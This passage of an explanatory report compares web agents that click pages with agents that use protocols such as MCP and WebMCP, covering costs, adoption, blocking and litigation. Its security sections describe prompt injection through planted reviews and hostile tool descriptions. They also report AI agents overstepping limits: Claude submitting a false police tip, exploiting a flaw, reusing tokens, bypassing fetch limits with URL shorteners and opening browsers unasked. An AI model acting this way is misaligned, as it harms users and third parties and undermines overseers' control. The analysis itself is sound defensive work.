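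| Bechard and colleagues, tasks that the MCP tools cover, GPT-5.4 | $0.35 | $0.35 | No clear saving |
| Bechard and colleagues, all tasks with one general API tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $4.56 | $0.20 | 1,150 |

The break-even point varies so much that a single figure would be misleading. A general API tool for complicated business software recovers its cost almost immediately. A protocol may never recover its cost if its tools are poor or if a cheap model calls them wastefully. GPT-5 mini used almost twice as many tokens through MCP as by clicking when it filled carts and checked out.

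Under the formula, protocols do better on busy sites because n is large there. A neighbourhood restaurant that gets 20 bookings a week from agents has about 1,040 a year, so at a saving of $0.10 each it would take 48 years to reach 50,000. If its booking software supplier serves 5,000 similar restaurants and can add the protocol for all of them at once, the restaurants together would reach 50,000 bookings in three and a half days. Small sites are therefore likely to get protocols through their suppliers, and a restaurant with a hand-built page is better off letting agents click.

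Upkeep makes the difference larger. If maintaining the tools costs $1,000 a year, a site needs 10,000 agent tasks a year to cover that. The restaurant's 1,040 bookings would save $104. The formula also adds up everybody's costs, but the site owner may pay F while the agent operator gets most of the saving.

Failed tasks can cost more than computing. Across all the tasks in the nekuda test, using WebMCP instead of screenshots with GPT saved less than $0.04 per success. But GPT failed about 10 times for every 100 successes with screenshots and about three times with WebMCP. If each failure costs the user $2 in time and trouble, WebMCP's lower failure rate saves another $0.13 per success. When failures are counted, a reliable protocol could be worthwhile on a site with far fewer visitors, though an incomplete one could cost more than it saves.

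### Cheaper models and AI-written code

Cheaper models favour clicking. If the price of computing falls by a factor of ten, so do b, p and the difference between them. A saving of $0.10 becomes $0.01, and the protocol needs 500,000 tasks to recover $5,000. In the shopping experiment, MCP saved an average of $0.32 per attempt across all tasks with GPT-5, but only $0.05 with GPT-5 mini. However, lower prices could lead people to give agents many more tasks, which would help busy sites reach the higher threshold.

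AI-written code favours protocols because it lowers the fixed cost, F. If a coding agent can add the booking tools for $500, the break-even point at a saving of $0.10 per task drops to 5,000 tasks, which the restaurant reaches in about five years. But if the saving also falls tenfold, to $0.01, the break-even point returns to 50,000 tasks. The cost of writing code may fall further than the cost of testing it, since a faulty tool can keep making wrong bookings for a whole evening.

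Agents can also write their own shortcuts without waiting for site owners. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), phone agents that made their own tools succeeded 4.47 percentage points more often than agents that only tapped the screen, and needed about 20% fewer interactions. Bechard and colleagues let their API agent keep notes on what had worked, and its average cost on ServiceNow fell from $0.78 to $0.44 per task. The notes did not reduce the cost on GitLab, whose API the model could already use well.

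*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents discover websites' private APIs and share what they find. This would weaken the argument from counting connections. Programmers would need a lot of time to write 20,000 custom links, but 20 agents that share their discoveries need only 1,000, one for each site. These links would be less dependable than a protocol, because one unannounced change to a site's private API would break the shared link for every agent.

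## Why protocols take longer, and when websites block agents

A protocol requires work from both the site owner and the agent operator, and each has reason to wait for the other. Until they do that work, agents can use most sites only by clicking through pages, and a site owner who dislikes agents can try to block them.

### Why each side waits

Booking tools are useless to a restaurant if no agent calls them, and an agent operator gains little from supporting a protocol that few restaurants use. A large company can break the deadlock by moving first, as Google is doing with UCP.

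Even when agents support a protocol, the restaurant may gain little, because clicking already brings in most of the bookings. With 20 bookings a week from agents, if a quarter of those agents can use WebMCP and clicking fails one time in ten, the restaurant's tools would handle five bookings a week. Only one every two weeks would otherwise have been lost, assuming the customer wouldn't have phoned instead. That gain shrinks as agents get better at clicking, so progress on the clicking part of Pichai's forecast slows the protocol part.

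The restaurant or its booking supplier also pays the fixed cost in the break-even formula, while the agent operator gets most of the savings in computing. An operator can offer something in return, as Google does by letting merchants that adopt UCP sell inside its AI products.

Rival standards also give website owners a reason to wait, since waiting can spare them rework. Those who built for the first version of Instant Checkout or the February draft of WebMCP soon had to redo the work.

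Some conventions are unsettled on the agents' side too. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. They found that 81.1% use an official software kit to communicate with the servers and 85.2% list their servers in a configuration file, but that the file has no standard name. The instructions for adding a restaurant's server can therefore differ between applications.

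### Sitemaps and UDDI

Two older standards also had to get many companies to describe themselves in a form software could read. One spread across the web, and the other shut down after about five years.

A sitemap is a file in which a website lists its pages for search engines. Google introduced the format in June 2005, and Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to support it in November 2006. A site owner could benefit without waiting for any other site to join. The software that runs many websites could write the file and keep it current, and owners already wanted search engines to find their pages and send them visitors.

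Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI) was more ambitious. IBM, Microsoft and Ariba, a maker of purchasing software, announced it in 2000. Companies would list themselves in a shared public directory, along with the services their programs offered over the web. In theory, a buyer's program could search the directory for a supplier of printer paper and learn how to send it an order. IBM, Microsoft and SAP shut the public directory in January 2006. They said it held more than 50,000 entries and called it a successful test, but it hadn't become a normal way to find suppliers. UDDI lasted longer inside large companies, which used it to catalogue their own programs.

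The biggest difference was how soon an owner benefited from the work. A sitemap was useful once a single search engine read it, but a UDDI entry was useless until buyers' programs searched the directory, and most businesses want to know a supplier before ordering from it. Companies also had to maintain their UDDI entries separately from their websites, so the entries easily went out of date.

Language models do remove one of UDDI's problems. Two paper suppliers in the directory could have quite different ordering systems, so a programmer had to write code for each, whereas an agent can work from the description of an MCP tool. But a good description doesn't bring customers. UCP can bring them, much as sitemaps brought visitors, because Google can send buyers to a shop as soon as it joins. A single restaurant's MCP server is more like a UDDI entry, since it brings in no orders until agents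 look for it.

### How many sites support the protocols

MCP looks very common or very rare, depending on what one counts. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gathers MCP servers from 17 online catalogues, called marketplaces. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviews earlier counts from GitHub, where developers publish code. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the web's traffic, looked at websites instead. For *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*, it scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, except those that agents have no reason to visit, such as advertising servers.

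| Measure | Count | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Servers on Baidu's MCP World | 45,340 | Collection from marketplaces |
| Servers on MCP Market, a Canadian marketplace | 30,136 | Collection from marketplaces |
| Servers on Tencent's marketplace | 1,088 | Collection from marketplaces |
| Open-source servers in an earlier GitHub study | 1,899 | Search of public code |
| Popular websites with an MCP Server Card or an API Catalog | Fewer than 15 | Cloudflare's scan, spring 2026 |

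Adding up the marketplace figures would count many servers more than once, because a developer can list one server in several places. The figures also include many experiments. The GitHub study counted only 583 projects as more than toys when it required at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to show approval.

The last figure, which webhosting.today reported in *Cloudflare Built a Tool That Scores Sites on AI Readiness* (2026), probably errs in the other direction, by undercounting. An MCP Server Card is a file at a fixed address that announces a site's server, and Search Engine Journal's *All You Need to Know About Cloudflare's Agent Readiness Score* notes that it's still a draft proposal. The count misses sites that have a working server but no card, and restaurants whose supplier runs the server on the supplier's own domain. Still, developers have built tens of thousands of MCP servers,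 and fewer than 15 cards were found. Most of those servers evidently aren't announced on well-known websites, where an agent running errands would look.

Cloudflare's scanner detects WebMCP by loading a page in a browser without a visible window and checking whether the page registers any tools. If it loads only the home page, it would miss tools that a restaurant registers only on its booking page. The spring scan came before Chrome's trial of WebMCP, so it can't show how many sites have joined since. For UCP, the scanner looks for a merchant's profile at a fixed address, but Cloudflare doesn't include the result in a site's score. The public evidence on UCP is mostly the names of large sellers and software suppliers that support it, so it is hard to tell how many shops have it or how often agents buy from them.

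Future counts of websites with WebMCP could rise quickly without showing how much agents can do through it. In *Give any website a WebMCP interface*, Cloudflare describes a switch in its control panel that adds WebMCP to a customer's domain. It comes with two sets of tools by default, one of which lets an agent check where an image came from. A restaurant could turn this on in a minute and appear in the next count, but agents still couldn't book a table through it.

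Adoption may come in jumps for a similar reason. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) tests which version of MCP live servers use, and compares the move between versions with earlier changes to internet protocols. A few large operators accounted for much of the early use of TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic. With QUIC, a faster way to deliver pages, large operators switched nearly everything at once, while organisations that ran their own servers took years. If booking tools follow the same pattern, thousands of restaurants will get them in the week their supplier is ready, and a restaurant with a hand-built site could wait years.

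### What restaurants, retailers and publishers want

A restaurant makes its money from meals, so it cares whether guests turn up but has little reason to care whether they book by telephone, click or protocol. Some people use software to book tables at popular restaurants and resell them, and New York passed a law in 2024 against selling reservations without the restaurant's agreement. A restaurant might therefore accept an agent that names a real customer and refuse one that doesn't.

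The booking supplier's interests can differ from the restaurant's. If the supplier also runs an app where restaurants pay for prominent placement, an agent that goes straight to one restaurant's available tables skips the app. The company best placed to add a protocol for thousands of restaurants may therefore hesitate to do so, even when the restaurants would welcome it.

A retailer can earn less when an agent places an order than when a person does. Suppose that one in five people who buy $115 running shoes also adds a $15 pair of socks. The socks bring in an average of $3 per order, which the retailer loses if an agent has instructions to buy one pair of shoes and nothing else. The agent also won't respond to advertising the way a person does. Amazon, which reported $56 billion in advertising revenue for 2024, therefore has far more at stake than a small shop that would be pleased to get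 the order.

With a protocol, the retailer at least controls what the agent receives. It can include a discount or a suggested extra in its reply and decide which functions to offer. That makes a protocol more attractive to the retailer than agents clicking through its pages, but not necessarily more attractive than no agents at all.

Publishers depend on visits because readers see advertisements or decide to subscribe while they are on the page. An agent that fetches an article and summarises it for the user brings the publisher neither ad views nor subscriptions. A protocol that only delivers the text more efficiently makes this worse. One that also collects a payment could help, and Cloudflare's scanner already checks for one such standard, x402, which lets a site answer a request with a price. The publisher would then depend on agent operators being willing to pay, and an operator that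 can get similar information elsewhere has little reason to.

### Does Google still send visitors?

Publishers' experience with Google Search makes them wary of agents. Google says it still sends the web a great deal of traffic. In August 2025 Liz Reid wrote on the company's blog that total clicks from Search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She added that the quality of the clicks had improved, meaning that fewer people went straight back to the results. She conceded that some sites were losing visitors while others, including forums and sites with videos and podcasts, were gaining them. Google didn't publish the figures behind these statements.

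Publishers cite several sets of figures on visits from search. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that didn't, and they clicked a link inside the summary about 1% of the time. Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, surveyed 19 of its members and found that visits from Google Search fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in May and June 2025. The Reuters Institute reported that search visits from Google to news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, based on data from the analytics company Chartbeat.

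None of these proves that AI summaries caused the whole loss. Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle, and people would click less after such questions anyway. The Chartbeat comparison starts in the month of a US presidential election, when interest in news is unusually high. But three different methods showed declines or fewer clicks, and Google's answer doesn't contradict them, because total clicks could hold steady while forums gain visits and news sites lose them, along with the revenue they bring.

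All of this evidence concerns people who read summaries on a results page, and the figures date from before Google began merging Search with its agents. An agent that reads for them could reduce visits further, so publishers have more reason than restaurants to refuse agents or charge them.

### How a site keeps agents out

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file that tells automated visitors which parts of a site to avoid. Cloudflare found one on 78% of the sites it scanned. A restaurant's might look like this:

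```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

The first rule disallows the whole site for GPTBot, which collects pages for training OpenAI's models. The second disallows customers' accounts for every other bot. The file is only a request, and a program can ignore it and open the disallowed pages anyway.

Site owners wrote these rules for crawlers, programs that visit huge numbers of pages on their own schedule to build a search index, for example. It's less clear that the rules cover an agent that opens one page because a user asked it to. According to Google's documentation for site owners, its crawlers obey the rules, while its programs that fetch a page at a user's request generally ignore them.

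A site owner who wants to do more than ask agents to stay away can use bot detection. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, looks for signs of automation, such as a visit from a data centre's network address or a form completed within a second. It can then block the visitor or show a CAPTCHA. Agents in remote browsers are easier to detect because they connect from data centres, while agents in the user's own browser have the user's home network address and login. Strict detection also blocks some real customers, which is a serious problem for a restaurant that needs to fill empty tables.

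The visitor can also identify itself. Each browser request carries a user-agent string, a short text that names the software, and an agent could put its own name there. But any program can write "Chrome" in that field, and any program can claim to be Google's agent. Web Bot Auth, which a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took up in 2025, replaces the claim with a signature:

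1. The agent operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and expires soon afterwards.
3. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and decides whether to let the agent in.

For the booking on 30 November, a simplified request could include these lines:

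```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796032800;expires=1796032860;
  keyid="poqkLG...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0Sq...:
```

`@authority` is the restaurant's domain, so another site couldn't take a signature the agent had sent it and reuse it at the restaurant. `created` and `expires` are a minute apart. The signature proves which operator runs the agent, but a login or a mandate is needed to show which user sent it and what that user allowed. Signing also doesn't entitle the agent to use the site. It lets the site's owner reliably identify and block the agent, so an operator that expects a refusal has good reason not to sign.

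### Whether a user's agent is a bot

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of posing as an ordinary Chrome browser when sites blocked its declared crawler. Cloudflare had set up new websites whose robots.txt files excluded all bots, then asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed some of the traffic to it, and that software fetching a page to answer a user's question is an assistant and shouldn't be treated like a crawler.

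Whether a website should block agents depends partly on why its owner blocks bots. If the owner wants to keep the servers from being overloaded, an agent that books one table is no more trouble than a customer. But an agent might check 50 restaurants to find one free table, which no customer would do by hand, and then the load starts to matter. If the owner wants people to see the advertisements, an agent is as bad as any crawler.

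### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The same question reached the courts in a case about Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for users. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store, and Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

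The two companies disagree on almost every point. The table combines arguments from the court filings with public statements reported in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) and by Customer Experience Dive and Mondaq.

| Issue | Amazon | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the store | Perplexity, through its agent | The user, through a browser |
| Permission | An outside app must identify itself and accept a refusal | Users have a "right to hire labor", including an AI assistant |
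| Customers' data | The agent puts it at risk | Login details stay on the user's device |
| Shopping | The agent bypasses a store tailored to each customer | Amazon wants to protect its advertising and upselling |

The last two arguments in the table are related, because the pages that Amazon tailors to each customer also carry its advertising. An agent that bypasses those pages harms both the tailoring and the advertising.

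On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken hacking laws, barred its agents from Amazon and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The order never took effect in practice, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

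The appeal depended on how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for what to click. The browser on the user's computer then contacts Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, stressed this in a brief filed jointly with Mozilla and others in April. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises their account, in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

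On 4 August 2026 three judges unanimously accepted that description and threw out the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person and the Assistant is a tool, so it is the user who accesses Amazon. In their view, sending instructions to the user's browser didn't by itself mean that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

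Amazon had relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to be sent through Facebook after being told to stop. The judges thought that case was mostly about whether Power Ventures had permission, and that it simply assumed the company had accessed Facebook's computers. In another case, a court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but neither company's servers contacted the site directly.

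The ruling is too narrow to be a victory for clicking agents in general. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open other claims against Perplexity and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In his comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users. If they are the ones who access the site, Amazon might have a claim against them. Amazon seems very unlikely to sue its customers over this, but it could close their accounts.

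On 10 September the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This latest ruling concerns only the temporary order, and the case continues in the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If that proves true of how Comet reaches Amazon, the August ruling loses its factual basis.

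Contract law has helped a website stop automated data collection before. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ Labs, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2022, but the district court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

### Amazon blocks Meta's agent

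Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, on 20 September 2026, before the courts had settled the matter. Meta had released Muse, a personal AI agent, in the US that month, and people downloaded it more than 730,000 times in five days. Users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that those terms require an agent to identify itself in its web requests. Amazon says Muse doesn't do this and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage.

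Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But Amazon's own Buy for Me feature buys products from other companies' websites for Amazon customers, and in early 2026 several small shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them.

Muse may also have a weaker legal position than Comet. Each copy of Muse runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of Meta's systems, so its requests to Amazon probably come from Meta's equipment rather than the user's. Ropes & Gray warn that courts may reach a different result when an agent contacts a site's servers directly. A Google agent that runs errands overnight from a data centre would face the same risk, but one that clicks in the user's own copy of Chrome would face much less. The background agents that Pichai described to Kantrowitz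 are therefore more vulnerable to bot detection and lawsuits.

TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. Blocking could speed up the adoption of protocols where a restaurant or shop wants agents to come on its own terms, since it can refuse clicks and still offer tools. But a retailer that wants customers on its own pages can refuse both, and then agents can't use the store in either of the ways Pichai forecasts.

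## What can go wrong on each route

Even at a restaurant that welcomes agents, a booking can go wrong in ways that harm the user. Someone may have planted text that diverts the agent, or the agent may do something nobody asked for. It may also have far more control over the user's accounts than the booking requires, which makes every other mistake more dangerous.

### Why agents obey text on a page

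A language model receives the agent operator's rules, the user's request and the text of the restaurant's page as one long sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to follow the user and treat the page as information. But this is a learned tendency, and models sometimes follow instructions in the page. A conventional booking program stores a customer's message in a field and has no step that would treat it as an instruction.

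Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Suppose the restaurant's booking page shows customer reviews, and one of them tells AI agents to send the user's contact details somewhere else. A person would ignore it, or might never see it if the text were the same colour as the background. An agent might act on it as if the user had asked. The attacker doesn't have to know who the user is. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can reach every agent that summarises it. Agents that can both read private data and act for the user are the most exposed, because an attacker can use them to send the data out.

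Attackers can reach a browsing agent through many parts of a page. In a post on its defences, Anthropic points out that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script could contain malicious instructions. It adds that an attacker who gains influence over a browser agent could have it open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. The restaurant controls only part of the text on its own page, since its booking supplier, its reviewers and perhaps an advertising company write the rest.

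### What a protocol removes and what it leaves

An agent that books through MCP reads much less text, written by fewer people, and never sees the reviews or advertisements. Many fields, such as `party_size`, also have no room for an instruction. If the agent's only tools are `find_tables` and `book_table`, the worst an attacker can make it do is look for tables and book one.

The model still reads some free text, such as the server's reply, "Booked for 4 on Fri 4 Dec", or an error message offering a later time. If the supplier added customer reviews to the results of `find_tables`, the planted review would reach the agent through the protocol. Few agents have only two tools. An agent that can also use the user's email could follow an instruction in a restaurant's reply by calling the email tool, even though the restaurant's own tools can do nothing harmful.

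Tool descriptions are also a risk, because the model reads them before it calls any tool. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool for adding two numbers. Its description also contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and include them as an extra input. The agent's software showed the user a simplified view of the tool, which made the instructions easy to miss. A hostile description can also change how an agent uses tools from other servers, and a server's owner can rewrite a description after the user has approved it.

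A real restaurant has little reason to attack its customers this way. The danger is greater when an agent gets servers from the big marketplaces, where the user has never heard of most of the developers. Agent operators can reduce this danger by showing users the full description and asking for approval again whenever it changes. In WebMCP, the page supplies the description, so the agent has to trust whoever controls the page's code.

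### Attack rates in tests

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on prompt injection. Some come from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company that holds public contests in attacking AI models. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and tried them in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data, deleted files or an unwanted payment. Other tests use attacks made specifically for them. The "extra safeguards" in the table of Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 are filters aimed at prompt injection.

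| Test | Measure | Without extra safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, tool use | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 0.0% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan, coding | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 0.3% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan, clicking on a computer screen | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 4.1% | Not reported |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Share of 1,100 attempts | 2.64% | 0% |
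| Computer screen, 14 scenarios, trained attacker | Share of 2,800 attempts | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger trained attacker | Share of 8,000 attempts | 56.87% | 12.80% |

In the Gray Swan rows, nearly all the successful attacks were on agents that clicked, which favours protocols. But the tasks and attacks differed between the settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The card also defines prompt injection as instructions hidden in content that an agent processes during a task, so the 0.0% is weak evidence about hostile tool descriptions.

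The coding row shows that structured access alone doesn't protect an agent. A coding agent works mostly with commands and text files, much as an agent using a protocol works with messages, yet the stronger attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts. This was partly due to another of Anthropic's safeguards, a filter that looks for hacking, which sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

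Results also depend heavily on the attacker. An earlier version of the same coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, and the new version succeeded in 90.93%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the model's failure rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in Anthropic's card for that model and 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 card, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false confidence. It cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

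The 0% for browsing may understate the risk. Professional attackers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models, so nobody tuned them to Fable 5.1 or its filters. The sample is also too small to rule out a low success rate. If an event never happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which is 0.27% for 1,100 attempts. But ten attempts at the same scenario aren't fully independent, and counting only the 110 scenarios raises the limit to 2.7%.

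Other companies' models did worse. The strongest rival in the Fable 5.1 card, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most others failed between 24% and 53%. On the smaller July version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and has an interest in the result, although the benchmark's other partners include the UK AI Security Institute and rival developers. The rivals' newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, came out after these tests.

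Agents that click through web pages have quickly become better at resisting attacks. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Fable 5.1's test, a trained attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-screen scenarios and succeeded at least once in two of them, or 14%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

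Even a low failure rate can matter on the open web, because one planted text reaches many agents. Fable 5.1's overall failure rate for a single Gray Swan attack was 0.1%. If 10,000 agents with that rate read the same malicious review, about ten would obey it. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### When an agent acts without an attacker

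An agent can also do harm when nobody has tried to manipulate it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Claude filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

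The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the submission. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Their statement said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the delay became part of the complaint.

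Two days after notifying the police, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
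- It used URL shorteners, services that provide a short address which forwards to another one, to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but it withheld most names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

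That judgement seems fair about the outcome in Philadelphia, but the outcome was due to the website, which marked the tip as spam and so kept it from the police. Nothing on Anthropic's side stopped Claude from sending it. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent time on it.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explains the URL shorteners well but the false tip less well, since Claude had no obvious barrier to overcome there. The form was open to anyone, and Claude had been told to make up tasks and do them. A restaurant's booking form is just as open, and an agent testing it could make a false reservation that leaves a table empty.

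### Which cases a protocol could have prevented

Suppose that each organisation had offered its functions through a protocol, and Claude had held a permission limited to its assignment.

| What Claude did | Would a narrow permission have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Sent the police a false tip | Yes, if it covered only reading about cases; no, if it covered sending tips |
| Submitted a government form instead of stopping before submission | Yes, if filling in and submitting were separate functions |
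| Got around a token or fee to reach data | Sometimes, depending on how the server checks tokens |
| Ran commands through a software flaw | No |
| Used URL shorteners to pass limits on fetching | Only if the tool didn't accept web addresses from the model |

The two forms are the clearest cases for a protocol. On a web page, the "Submit" button sits right under the last box, so an agent that has filled in the form needs only one more click to send it. With a protocol, the server could reject the form unless the agent had permission to submit it. But once the agent has that permission, a false tip with the right fields in the right format looks the same as a true one, because no schema can check whether the sender knows something about a murder.

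Tokens are harder to secure. Rijo (2026) mentions in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude reused access tokens. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. A server can prevent reuse by tying each token to one agent's secret key and making the token expire quickly, but its developers have to build that in.

A permission can't stop an agent from exploiting a software flaw, because the flaw lets the agent skip the permission check. MCP servers are software too, so they can also have flaws. The URL shorteners also weaken the case for protocols, since Claude was already using a structured tool. Unlike `book_table`, which doesn't take a web address, a tool that fetches any address gives the model a lot of freedom, and its limits are hard to write well.

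All of these answers assume that the agent can't also use the website. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), the developer Simon Willison described how freely a model may switch methods. He asked Claude Fable 5 why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared in his software, then left his desk. When he came back, it had opened Firefox and gone to the part of the program with the fault, and it later opened Safari too. He hadn't told it to use a browser and didn't think it could control one in that setup. The result was harmless, but if the restaurant's MCP server refused an agent's request, the same persistence could lead the agent to try the booking page instead. When an agent can use both routes in Pichai's forecast, a restriction on one is effective only if the other has it too.

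### How much an agent is allowed to do

When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie that identifies the user on later visits, so an agent working in that browser has the same access as the user. On a restaurant account, it can book a table, but it can also cancel an existing booking, change the phone number or spend money with a saved card. If the user is also logged in to email or a bank in the same browser, the agent can often reach those accounts too.

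A protocol can grant much less. The OAuth token that a booking supplier issues for MCP could contain details like these:

```json
{
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "client_id": "example-agent",
  "aud": "https://bookings.example",
  "scope": "bookings.create",
  "iat": 1796032800,
  "exp": 1796033400
}
```

`sub` identifies the customer, and `client_id` identifies the agent's software. `aud` names the server that should accept the token, and `scope` lists what the token allows, which here is only making bookings. `iat` and `exp` are the times when the token starts and stops working, ten minutes apart. The supplier's server checks these details on every call. If an attacker persuades the agent to cancel the birthday dinner, the server rejects the request because the token doesn't cover cancellations.

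Unlike training, a ten-minute access token with narrow permissions limits what an agent can do even when the model has been completely fooled. But a token for `bookings.create` doesn't restrict the agent to one table for four on Friday, so the agent could make 30 bookings before the token expires unless the server also limits the number. An OAuth extension published in 2023 lets an agent request permission for one specific action, but both sides have to support it. Signed purchase mandates set similar limits on what an agent can buy.

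Suppliers also decide how finely to divide permissions. If a supplier offers a single scope that covers everything in a customer's account, its token gives the agent nearly as much power as a browser login. WebMCP doesn't narrow the agent's authority this way, because its tools run with the user's login and the agent can still click on the rest of the page.

### Watching a page and checking a message

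One safety advantage of page browsing is that people can watch it. If the agent picks Saturday instead of Friday, "Sat 5 Dec" appears in the date box, and a user who is paying attention can stop it. The user can't see a message to an MCP server unless the agent's software displays it. They might see only the agent's summary, which could be wrong for the same reason as the booking.

This advantage is often small in practice, because few people will watch an agent work through 15 steps, and nobody watches a background agent run an errand overnight. A page can also contain instructions in the DOM that the agent reads but a person can't see on the screen.

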